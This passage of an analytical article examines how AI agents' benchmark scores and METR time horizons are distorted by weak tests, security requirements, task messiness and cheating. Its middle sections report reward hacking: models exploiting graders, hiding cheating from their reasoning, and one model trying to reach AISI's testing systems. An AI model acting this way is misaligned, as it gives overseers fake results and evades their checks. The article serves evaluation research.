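They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each passing patch and the golden patch. The tests revealed differences in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because the task may not specify the behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. If they had counted every difference as an error, their estimate would have been almost three times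 as high.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later produced a higher estimate on the same benchmark in *SWE-ABS*. They had GPT-5 write patches that looked plausible but were wrong, and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents, while the UTBoost tests had rejected only 1% of the same patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place.

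Adding tests can also create false fails. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and had to correct those for 53 of the 500 tasks, because they required details specific to the golden patch. In one of their own examples, the task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The golden patch converts the password to text first, and the new test rejects 25 patches that skip this step, because they fail if the password is a number. It is debatable whether those patches are wrong, since that depends on whether anyone would reasonably supply a number.

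*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough audit so far, examined 4,487 passing attempts by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and recent versions of Claude Opus. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the attempt might violate, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second AI agent agreed that the description required the behaviour. The second agent's check was meant to prevent attempts from being marked wrong merely because they differed from the reference solution.

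The audit rejected 34.4% of the passing attempts. In one case, the agent had to let users replace selected elements of a list. Its code worked when the new values came from a separate list, but if a user tried to reverse a list by assigning it to itself, the code overwrote values that it still had to copy. The benchmark's tests used only separate lists.

The last column of the table, derived from Yao and colleagues' counts, shows the number of rejected passes divided by the number of all bad attempts. Every attempt that failed the original tests is counted as bad.

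| Benchmark | Score before audit | Score after audit | Passes rejected | Bad work that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 36.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passes that the audit rejected varies sevenfold across the benchmarks, but about a quarter of the bad work had passed on every one. The audit rejected a much larger share of passes on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because DeepSWE's tasks are harder. Agents produce more bad work on harder tasks, so a larger share of what passes is bad. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak tests, but they let through about the same share of bad work as the other benchmarks' tests.

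If the tests accept a quarter of the bad work at every task length, the measured 50% horizon is about 2.2 times the true one, and the measured 80% horizon is about 1.5 times the true one. The doubling time doesn't change if all models have the same slope.

These figures are uncertain, partly because Yao and colleagues checked only for false passes and didn't correct the "after" scores for false fails. Some attempts that failed the original tests were probably correct, especially on the two SWE-bench benchmarks, and leaving them out would raise the last column for those benchmarks. Yao and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.5 to write the new tests. Their cheaper method, which reuses tests from a few attempts on all other attempts at the same task, rejected 64% of passes on three of the benchmarks, while the full audit rejected 43%. The full audit also rejected only half of the passes that the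 cheaper method rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which leave room for different verdicts on the same code.

### Repairing the tasks

Many of these faults are avoidable. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for judging separately whether a task can be solved only with the ability it is meant to measure and whether a positive grade means that the agent solved it. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws of each kind in seven.

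On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that returned nothing scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o. Some requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the benchmark counted doing nothing as the right response to them. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, weak tests inflated the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

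The checklist recommends checking the tests by hand, measuring how much of the code they exercise, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and supplying a program that solves each task to prove it can be solved. Zhu and colleagues assessed benchmarks by hand, one at a time. The later audits used AI agents, which can inspect thousands of tasks. They also show that good tests can't be written entirely in advance. When Yao and colleagues ran the SWE-ABS method on three newer benchmarks, the SWE-ABS tests caught only a tenth of the attempts that their own audit rejected. Test writers had to anticipate mistakes, while the auditors could read what each agent had written.

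The January 2026 revision of METR's suite included repairs of this kind. METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and the human times of 26, with 13 tasks changed in both ways. Counting the 15 tasks it removed, the revision affected 68 of the original 170, or 40%. Repairs to confusing instructions should mostly reduce false fails, and repairs to tasks that were easy to cheat on should reduce false passes. Corrections to faulty scoring can reduce either kind of error.

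The published results don't show how much the repairs changed the horizons, because METR added new tasks at the same time. It also moved to different evaluation software, but it ran three models on both suites with the new software, which removes that complication:

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 57 min |
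| o3 | 78 min | 119 min |

The large rise in o3's time horizon could come from repaired tasks, new tasks or revised human times. Isolating the effect of the repairs would require scoring the same models on the 155 surviving tasks before and after the changes. The cause matters for the trend as well as for individual models' time horizons, because the doubling time measured from 2023 onwards fell from 165 to 131 days when the suite changed.

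### When code must also be secure

Better tests bring the measurement closer to the task as described. To be fit to deploy, code must also meet requirements that the person asking may not think to mention. Researchers have gone furthest in automating tests for one such requirement, security. Their benchmarks count an attempt as a success only if it passes both functional and security tests. Both are needed because, as the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) notes, a program that does nothing passes every security test.

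BaxBench, one of the earlier benchmarks of this kind, has models write the server side of web applications, then tests the code with automated attacks designed by experts. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) test agents on existing projects instead. They searched open-source software for changes that had fixed a security hole. For each change, they removed the affected feature and asked agents to write it again. The resulting benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks. Its functional tests come from the project before the fix, and its security tests come from the fix itself. The researchers checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended too closely on the original solution.

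Claude Sonnet 4, running in the agent program SWE-agent, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure.

Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, a security company, keeps a leaderboard based on SusVibes and has added results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.4 result comes from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026).

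| Model | Agent program | Functional tests | Functional and security tests | Working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | 93.0% | 28.5% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

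The four Claude models ran in the same agent program. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the functional score rose by 33 points, while the share of working code that was secure barely changed. By September 2026, with Fable 5.1, that share had tripled. Progress on functional tests therefore doesn't reliably bring progress on security, but security can improve quickly. Some of the increase may come from memorization, since the original fixes are public. Endor Labs confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Fable 5.1, 16 of which involved recalling a solution from training.

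SusVibes reports the size of its tasks in lines of code rather than human time, so it can't give a horizon directly. An agent with only 43% of its working code secure at every task length would have no 50% horizon if success required security. If the security requirement instead lowered the log-odds of success by the same amount at every length, the scores in the table would imply, with a slope of 0.86, a horizon about 17 times shorter for Fable 5.1 and about 50 times shorter for Opus 4.6. These factors are rough, but they illustrate how much faster a horizon that includes security could have grown during 2026 than one based on functional tests alone.

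We shouldn't apply these penalties to ordinary programming. In every SusVibes task, a human programmer first wrote an insecure version that someone later had to fix, so the original human versions would score 100% on the functional tests and zero on security. Fable 5.1's 37.4% is therefore better than the original programmers' result, but the tasks were chosen because those programmers had made a mistake. Most programming tasks offer fewer opportunities for such mistakes, so the penalty on a typical set of tasks is probably smaller.

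It is also debatable whether an agent should fail for breaking a requirement that the task never stated. Under OpenAI's standard for SWE-bench, a test for an undescribed function is a fault in the benchmark. A competent engineer couldn't infer that a function must be called `get_annotation`, but should know that a password check mustn't help attackers. It is less clear whether an engineer should know about obscure weaknesses, so a security test for one of those may be closer to a false fail.

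In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents that already had a general reminder to consider security improved only modestly when given further security instructions. Naming the type of weakness to avoid raised Sonnet 4's combined score in SWE-agent from 11.8% to 15.1%, but its functional score fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. Asking the agent to identify the likely risks itself gave a combined score of 14.5% and a functional score of 50.0%. Some of the code that had been both correct and secure no longer worked.

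*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports better results from instructions. A general request to follow good security practice, worded as in BaxBench, substantially improved the code of all three agents that wrote server programs from scratch. Newer models may follow such requests better, or a new program may be easier to secure than a feature in a large existing project.

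Meeting the stricter criterion also adds the cost of review to the cost of running the agent. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), written for Endor Labs, puts the cost of generating a verified secure fix with Fable 5.1 at about $10. Without security tests, someone would have had to read every patch from the same run to tell which were secure, at a cost of about $7,800 in human time. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem is real for any company that lacks the ready-made tests that benchmarks provide for identifying successful attempts.

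### When code must survive later changes

Correct, secure code can still make the next change harder, as with the warnings that bypassed the helper function in the FrontierCode example. A benchmark can detect such problems by having an agent make a series of changes, each building on the agent's earlier code, and running all the tests after each change. Small faults then accumulate. If each change has a 90% chance of leaving the code sound, the chance that ten in a row all do so is only 35%.

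There is much less evidence on what happens to code after it is accepted than on its security. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that the usual coding benchmarks score each task in a controlled run and don't track accepted code afterwards. It compares how pull requests from agents and humans in the same projects fare after merging. The chains of specifications in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* offer a more controlled way to study successive changes. Neither approach yet provides an acceptance share that we could put into the horizon formula.

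In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents worked on C and C++ projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. Every agent produced secure solutions less often when the surrounding code was insecure. An agent that leaves weaknesses behind may therefore do worse on its own later tasks. METR's time horizon reflects this effect only within a single long task, because each new task starts from files that someone else prepared.

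## How runs that break the rules are counted

Some attempts pass the tests because the agent cheated, for instance by finding the expected answer and submitting it. A pass is also false when incorrect code passes weak tests, but in that case the agent tried to do the task. After a cheating run, nobody knows whether the agent could have done the task properly. In June 2026, one model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating runs were counted.

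About a year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) had described increasingly clear cases of reward hacking on METR's own tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers didn't intend.

### How METR finds and rescores cheating

METR's reviewers check each flagged run for exploited bugs and forbidden strategies before they change its score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, a monitor built on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27. Reviewers judged that 14 were real cheating and marked them as failures. Those 14 runs were about 4% of the total, but rescoring them cut the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes and lowered the top of the confidence interval from ten hours to six.

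Nearly half of the flags were false alarms, so the monitor couldn't have replaced the reviewers. It had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects methods nobody has seen before. An undetected cheating run counts as a success. The reviewers also rescored only unambiguous cases, so borderline runs still counted as successes. Both kinds of run make the published horizon somewhat too long, even by METR's own definition.

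Reviewers can't rely on a model's own account to tell whether it cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

### Shortcuts that nobody forbade

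An agent that breaks into the grading program has cheated whether or not the instructions mention it. Other shortcuts are harder to classify. In one run, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max noticed that 76 of 117 programming problems in its data already came with correct solutions, and it considered using those first. Reusing them is sensible if the task is to produce correct answers, but defeats the purpose if the task is to write a program that can solve new problems. METR quotes the model's reasoning for its odd wording and doesn't say how it scored the run.

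AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Models often acknowledged such actions but described them as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI gives a similar explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the 11-hour and 270-hour horizons, saying that it is overeager to finish tasks and tends to read instructions too permissively.

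The wording of the instructions therefore affects the measurement. METR believes that both the general prompt in its agent program and the exact text of each task can change how often a model cheats. If an added sentence turned some cheating runs into honest attempts, the horizon would rise or stay the same when cheating counts as failure, because some of those attempts may succeed, and fall or stay the same when cheating counts as success. Clearer instructions would narrow the gap between the two figures.

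Instructions not to cheat probably wouldn't close the gap. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

Cheating rates also differ between sets of tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent program. In AISI's hacking tests, Sol wasn't the worst. The news site The Decoder gives these rates of attempted cheating:

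| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, and with samples of that size the difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. The rates also count all attempts to cheat, most of which may not have raised a score, whereas METR's horizon changes only when cheating makes a run look successful. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

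### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested Sol before its release and calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Under the standard rule, Sol's time horizon is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and shorter than Mythos Preview's. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not the choice of rule, so the other two estimates can lie far outside it.

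The 270-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR's suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours when it tested Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. On a fitted curve with a slope of 0.86, a model with a 270-hour horizon would succeed at about 87% of 30-hour tasks. A suite like this has no tasks that such a model would fail half the time, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

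A small number of runs produces the difference. With the same slope, an 11.3-hour horizon implies 43% success on 16-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon implies 92%. Over 30 runs (five tasks with six runs each), that is a difference of about 15 successes on the longest tasks in the suite. METR doesn't say how many of Sol's runs it classed as cheating.

Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks are informative because the fitting procedure estimates the length at which success drops to half, and a model as strong as Sol passes nearly all the short ones. Suppose Sol cheats in all six runs of a 20-hour task. These count as six failures under the standard rule and six successes under the most generous one. If METR discards the runs, the task drops out of the data, and the curve at that length depends on the remaining tasks. The upper limit of 11,400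 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data barely constrain the horizon from above.

A model may cheat mostly when it is stuck. AISI once ran a hacking task that a setup mistake had made impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it attempted to reach AISI's own testing systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. An honest attempt would certainly have failed. If most of Sol's cheating runs were of this kind, discarding them removes likely failures and makes the horizon too long. Discarding them would only add noise if Sol cheated at random.

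OpenAI's explanation suggests that an overeager model may also take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly, just because the shortcut is there. Discarding such runs removes likely successes. Some test environments are also easier to exploit than others, so the remaining tasks aren't a random sample of long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for a quick safety judgment. But because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, the result isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

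### What each rule assumes

All three rules are guesses about how the agent would have done without cheating. Suppose that, on tasks of a given length, the agent succeeds honestly in a share p of runs and scores by cheating in a share c. Suppose too that it could have succeeded honestly in a share u of those cheating runs. Its success rate without cheating would then be

p + uc

Counting cheating as failure sets u to 0, and counting it as success sets u to 1. Discarding the cheating runs gives a success rate of p/(1 − c), the same as setting u to the success rate in the honest runs. If an agent has one honest success, two honest failures and three cheating runs on a task, its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success and 33% if the cheating runs are discarded.

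The table shows roughly what this means for Sol by combining its lowest and highest horizons. It assumes that both curves have a slope of 0.86, that the higher horizon is exactly 270 hours, and that u is the same at every task length.

| Cheating runs that could have succeeded honestly (u) | 50% horizon without cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours |
| 10% | 14 hours |
| 25% | 21 hours |
| 50% | 55 hours |
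| All | 270 hours |

Sol's horizon would be 71 hours only if u were about 56%. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, its horizon would be much closer to 11 hours than to 71. Every estimate above 30 hours in the table has the same weakness as the original 270-hour estimate. The lower estimates are less speculative, and they suggest that the standard rule is not far off unless Sol often cheated on tasks it could have completed without cheating.

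Evaluators could estimate u directly by closing the loophole in each affected task and running the model again. This would take far less work than a whole new evaluation. But the model might find another loophole, and some repairs would change the task's difficulty.

### Other models with two figures

GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart on 10 April 2026, is a less extreme case. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a horizon of about 5.7 hours if runs that cheat are counted as failures and about 13 hours if they are counted as successes. The article is AI-generated, attributes these figures to an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes a time horizon as how long a model can work by itself.

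| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 45 min | 3 h 48 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 5.7 h | about 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 h | more than 270 h | at least 24 |

Newer models work closer to the top of the suite, where each rescored run moves the curve further, so the ratio can grow even if newer models don't cheat more than older ones.

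Smith also points out that GPT-5.4 trails Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, under the standard rule (5.7 hours) but passes it under the generous rule (13 hours). The second comparison applies the generous rule only to GPT-5.4, and counting Opus's cheating runs as successes might raise its horizon too. Cotra gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus, which includes both of GPT-5.4's figures, so neither rule shows which model is better.

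### Ability and conduct

The best argument for counting cheating as failure is that the client didn't get what they asked for. In the file-conversion task from METR's suite, a script that copies the correct output from elsewhere on the machine is useless once the company runs it on its own records. Someone choosing an agent for unsupervised work needs to know how often it does the job as asked, so a run that ends in a fake result should count as a failure, or perhaps as something worse, because an open failure is easier to notice.

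The standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, so the horizon measures conduct as well as ability. If OpenAI trained Sol to stop cheating and changed nothing else, its horizon under this rule would probably rise even though its programming skill had not improved, because Sol would honestly complete some of the tasks it used to cheat on.

People who worry about dangerous capabilities have reason to prefer the generous rule, because a model that cheats on a test might do the work honestly with a different prompt, and finding a flaw in a test environment can itself take considerable skill. METR used the generous figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a rough ceiling. It counted successful cheating runs as legitimate, removed seven tasks that seemed broken, and got a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. Even that was too short to change its conclusion that the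 model posed little risk. For Sol, the generous rule gives a ceiling of more than 270 hours, which is too high to rule out much.

The generous figure also isn't really a time horizon, because the human time for a task is the time people need to solve it properly. If a task takes 20 hours to solve properly but a person could find the loophole in one hour, an agent that uses the loophole has done something as hard as a one-hour task. Counting that run as a success at 20 hours credits the agent with work it didn't do. To put exploits on the same scale, METR would have to measure how long people take to find them.

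An agent's conduct in tests may also be a poor guide to its conduct at work. Transformer reports that OpenAI examined real coding tasks from its own employees and found that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400. AISI's monitor caught it trying to cheat in about one run in eight. The two rates measure different things, and the first covers only fairly serious misbehaviour. Still, most real work has no hidden answer for an agent to find, so a company might see fewer fake results than one would expect from Sol's test record. They might also be harder to detect, because nobody there is likely to review every run the way METR does.

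## Results on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check

Agents do much better at some kinds of work than at others that take people equally long, and they tend to do best where a program can check the result. The evidence here compares different tasks, rather than different verdicts on the same code as in the maintainer studies, so it can't give an acceptance share. If an agent completes a week-long programming project but fails at a day of strategic planning, the planning may have a stricter completion criterion, but it may also be harder for AI, rarer in training, or more dependent on knowledge the agent doesn't have. Comparing tasks can still show how well a time horizon measured on checkable work applies to other work.

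### Rebuilding whole programs

The tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, are about as easy to check as any software task. The agent has to write a working copy of an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and look at example tests, but it has no internet access. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression software.

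Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and an attempt succeeds only if its output matches the original program's exactly on every one. The agent can run about two thirds of the tests while it works. The rest are hidden so that it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. Epoch AI scores the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, because the code could otherwise call the original. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

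MirrorCode's tests cover nearly the whole specification. An agent that is unsure what output to produce can run the original program and see, whereas a SWE-bench test can require a function name that is not in the task description. MirrorCode's tests still check only behaviour, so an attempt could pass with code that no maintainer would want.

One task in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The human time is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest.

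Under the benchmark's rule, this attempt failed because even the best versions of gotree missed one of the 2,001 tests, which involved a niche command for date annotations. Epoch AI considers these versions near-perfect, and a client would probably agree. With so many tests, even a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each one independently would pass them all only about 14% of the time.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports the June 2026 results. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI thinks the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Its current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses different limits on tokens and time, so its scores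 aren't comparable with these.

A 56% solve rate is an average over programs of very different sizes, so it doesn't translate into a time horizon. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months, which puts the agents' current limit somewhere below that. Models may have seen the original code in training, since most of the programs are open source. But agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed at some that did, so memorization probably isn't the main explanation for their successes.

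Even with these caveats, gotree is far beyond what we would expect from METR's main suite. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 would succeed at about 20% of two-week tasks and 4% of 17-week tasks.

### How checking helps the agent

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter suggested that an agent can build these programs one small piece at a time because they are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall design. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. If gotree's 40 commands were fully separate, a job of 2 to 17 weeks would amount to 40 tasks of roughly 2 to 17 hours each, much closer to the horizons METR measures.

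But the agent has to get all of them right. With a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, it would succeed at about 86% of two-hour tasks, and its chance of completing 40 in a row would be well under 1%. If it could tell when a command was wrong and had up to three independent tries at each, its chance of completing all 40 would rise to about 89%. Real retries aren't independent, because agents often fail at the same thing repeatedly, but the calculation shows how much an agent gains from being able to check its own work.

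A task can be easy for the evaluator to mark but hard for the agent to check. Kwa and colleagues found that two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function using queries that had to be used sparingly. A program could score the answer instantly, but the agent couldn't easily check it. More generally, the agents they studied often couldn't judge their own solutions without unit tests or an answer-checking script.

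METR reached a similar conclusion in its Frontier Risk Report, for which it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that when progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding programs, finding security holes and making code faster. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

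The finding is a broad expert judgement, not a controlled comparison. It draws on six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of how they use agents, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Some of the areas where agents are weak aren't hard for an evaluator to mark. For example, METR can easily see whether its monitors caught an agent, but the agent may get no warning until it is too late. A lack of feedback during the work would therefore explain the result at least as well as a stricter standard at the end.

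### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether agents do worse on "messy" tasks within METR's suite. They listed 16 features they expected to make real work harder than a benchmark. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which of these features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of features present is the task's messiness score.

Several features concern how a task is judged complete. The instructions may not fully explain the scoring, or a solution may meet every stated condition and still be useless for its purpose. For example, a small language model might reach the required accuracy but take a minute to produce each word. Others concern the work itself, which may involve irreversible mistakes, scarce resources, opponents, or surroundings that change while the agent works.

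The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

After accounting for task length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. For an agent with a slope of 0.86, a drop in success rate from 50% to 42% corresponds to a time horizon about a third shorter. Extending this to a research paper is guesswork. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time on a task of average messiness, its success rate on a paper with a messiness score of 9 would be 3% if each point kept lowering the rate by 8 percentage points, but 13% if each point kept lowering the log-odds by the same amount.

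Among tasks that take people less than an hour, AI agents' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half. This is some of the best evidence that time horizons measured on clean tasks show the right trend, even if the horizons themselves are too long. However, a program could score the tasks in both halves, so the comparison is weak evidence about work that only a person can judge.

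The size of the penalty is less certain than the trend. Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected the models of the time to struggle with, which may exaggerate the effect and make it a poor predictor of how later models perform. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the suite has very few tasks that are both short and messy.

Making a task messier doesn't always make it harder for an agent. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a set of research papers and replaced the file names with meaningless ones. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed. The new instructions didn't include the phrase, so o1 searched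 more widely. The experiment had only about a hundred runs, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a later analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, found even less of a pattern. It used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its score and whether the task resembled common training material. It then compared these ratings with how much better or worse four recent models did on each task than expected from the task's length. Almost none of the features made a clear difference, including those its author had considered most promising beforehand.

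This doesn't necessarily contradict the messiness result. Adding up 16 features averages out some of the errors in individual labels. The later analysis tested features separately and used a stricter significance threshold because it ran so many tests. Its author still thinks that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that METR's suite is too uniform to show it. The post also mentions METR's suggestion that agents do better on MirrorCode than on this suite because MirrorCode tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

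### Work that depends on knowing the project

Messiness scores leave out much of what an experienced employee knows about a project. A trial by Kwa and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five real issues from METR's internal coding work, splitting one in two, and did not require that a program could check the results. METR's maintainers graded the code as they would a pull request, giving the top score to code they could merge as it stood.

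One issue required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer could do this in five minutes, but the models didn't succeed once in about 30 runs. Their failure is unsurprising when the task is measured in contractors' time, because a contractor who was new to the project needed 93 minutes and o1's horizon at the time was 39 minutes.

Agents can therefore look much worse on real work than on a benchmark just because the real tasks are labeled with maintainers' completion times and the benchmark tasks with contractors'. Attributing the whole difference to a stricter completion criterion would overstate the criterion's effect. Six tasks are too few to estimate the difference that remains after accounting for whose times were used.

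How difficult work is to check also depends on who checks it. Knowing the project helped people judge the work as well as do it. Different maintainers' scores for the same code had correlations of 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors' scores. Maintainers were also faster, taking 3.5 minutes per review while contractors took 8.

### Other domains and freelance pay

Time horizons also vary widely between domains that are all fairly easy to check. In the January 2026 note, METR reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where the agent works from images of the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. A program can often tell whether an agent has changed the right setting or filled in the right form, so a strict completion criterion is an unlikely cause. METR also puts Claude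 Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, although the result is easy to check.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer has about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, with payments totaling more than $1 million. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and a model's success rate, although we would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and agents to fail at them more often. The METR note's author writes that he still can't explain this result.

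Pay may be a poor measure of working time, since it also depends on urgency and on what the client expects the job to involve. But if success on these jobs really doesn't fall as human time increases, their slope is close to zero, and a time horizon would be at least as unstable for them as for the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

### The criticism that METR's tasks are unrealistic

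In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these differences make METR's chart almost worthless as a guide to real work. He points out that no model in the original paper's graph of messier tasks succeeded at more than 30% of them. He thinks this graph should have been the headline result, since METR itself regards messier tasks as more like real work.

The 30% figure is a fair reason not to read the main chart as a measure of employability, but it isn't a better measure of time horizon. Messier tasks are also longer on average, so the figure reflects both length and messiness. The 8-point penalty per messiness feature is a better estimate of how much difficulty messiness adds. The 30% figure is also out of date, because the newest model in the paper was o3.

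Witkin's more serious objection is to how METR measured the human times. METR recruited its contractors largely through its staff's professional network, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Supporters of the chart reply that errors in the human times would change every horizon by the same factor and leave the trend unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform. If specialists would shorten long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, the true range of task lengths is narrower than METR's, and horizons have grown more slowly than the chart suggests.

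METR didn't comment before the article appeared. Its January note addresses many of the same points, though not as a direct reply. The note concedes that METR's tasks are better defined, less messy and less dependent on prior knowledge than real work, and that top engineers would be faster than the contractors. It defends the growth rate as the paper's main result, arguing that the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that changed with length would have little effect on the doubling time. It also reports a colleague's objection that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

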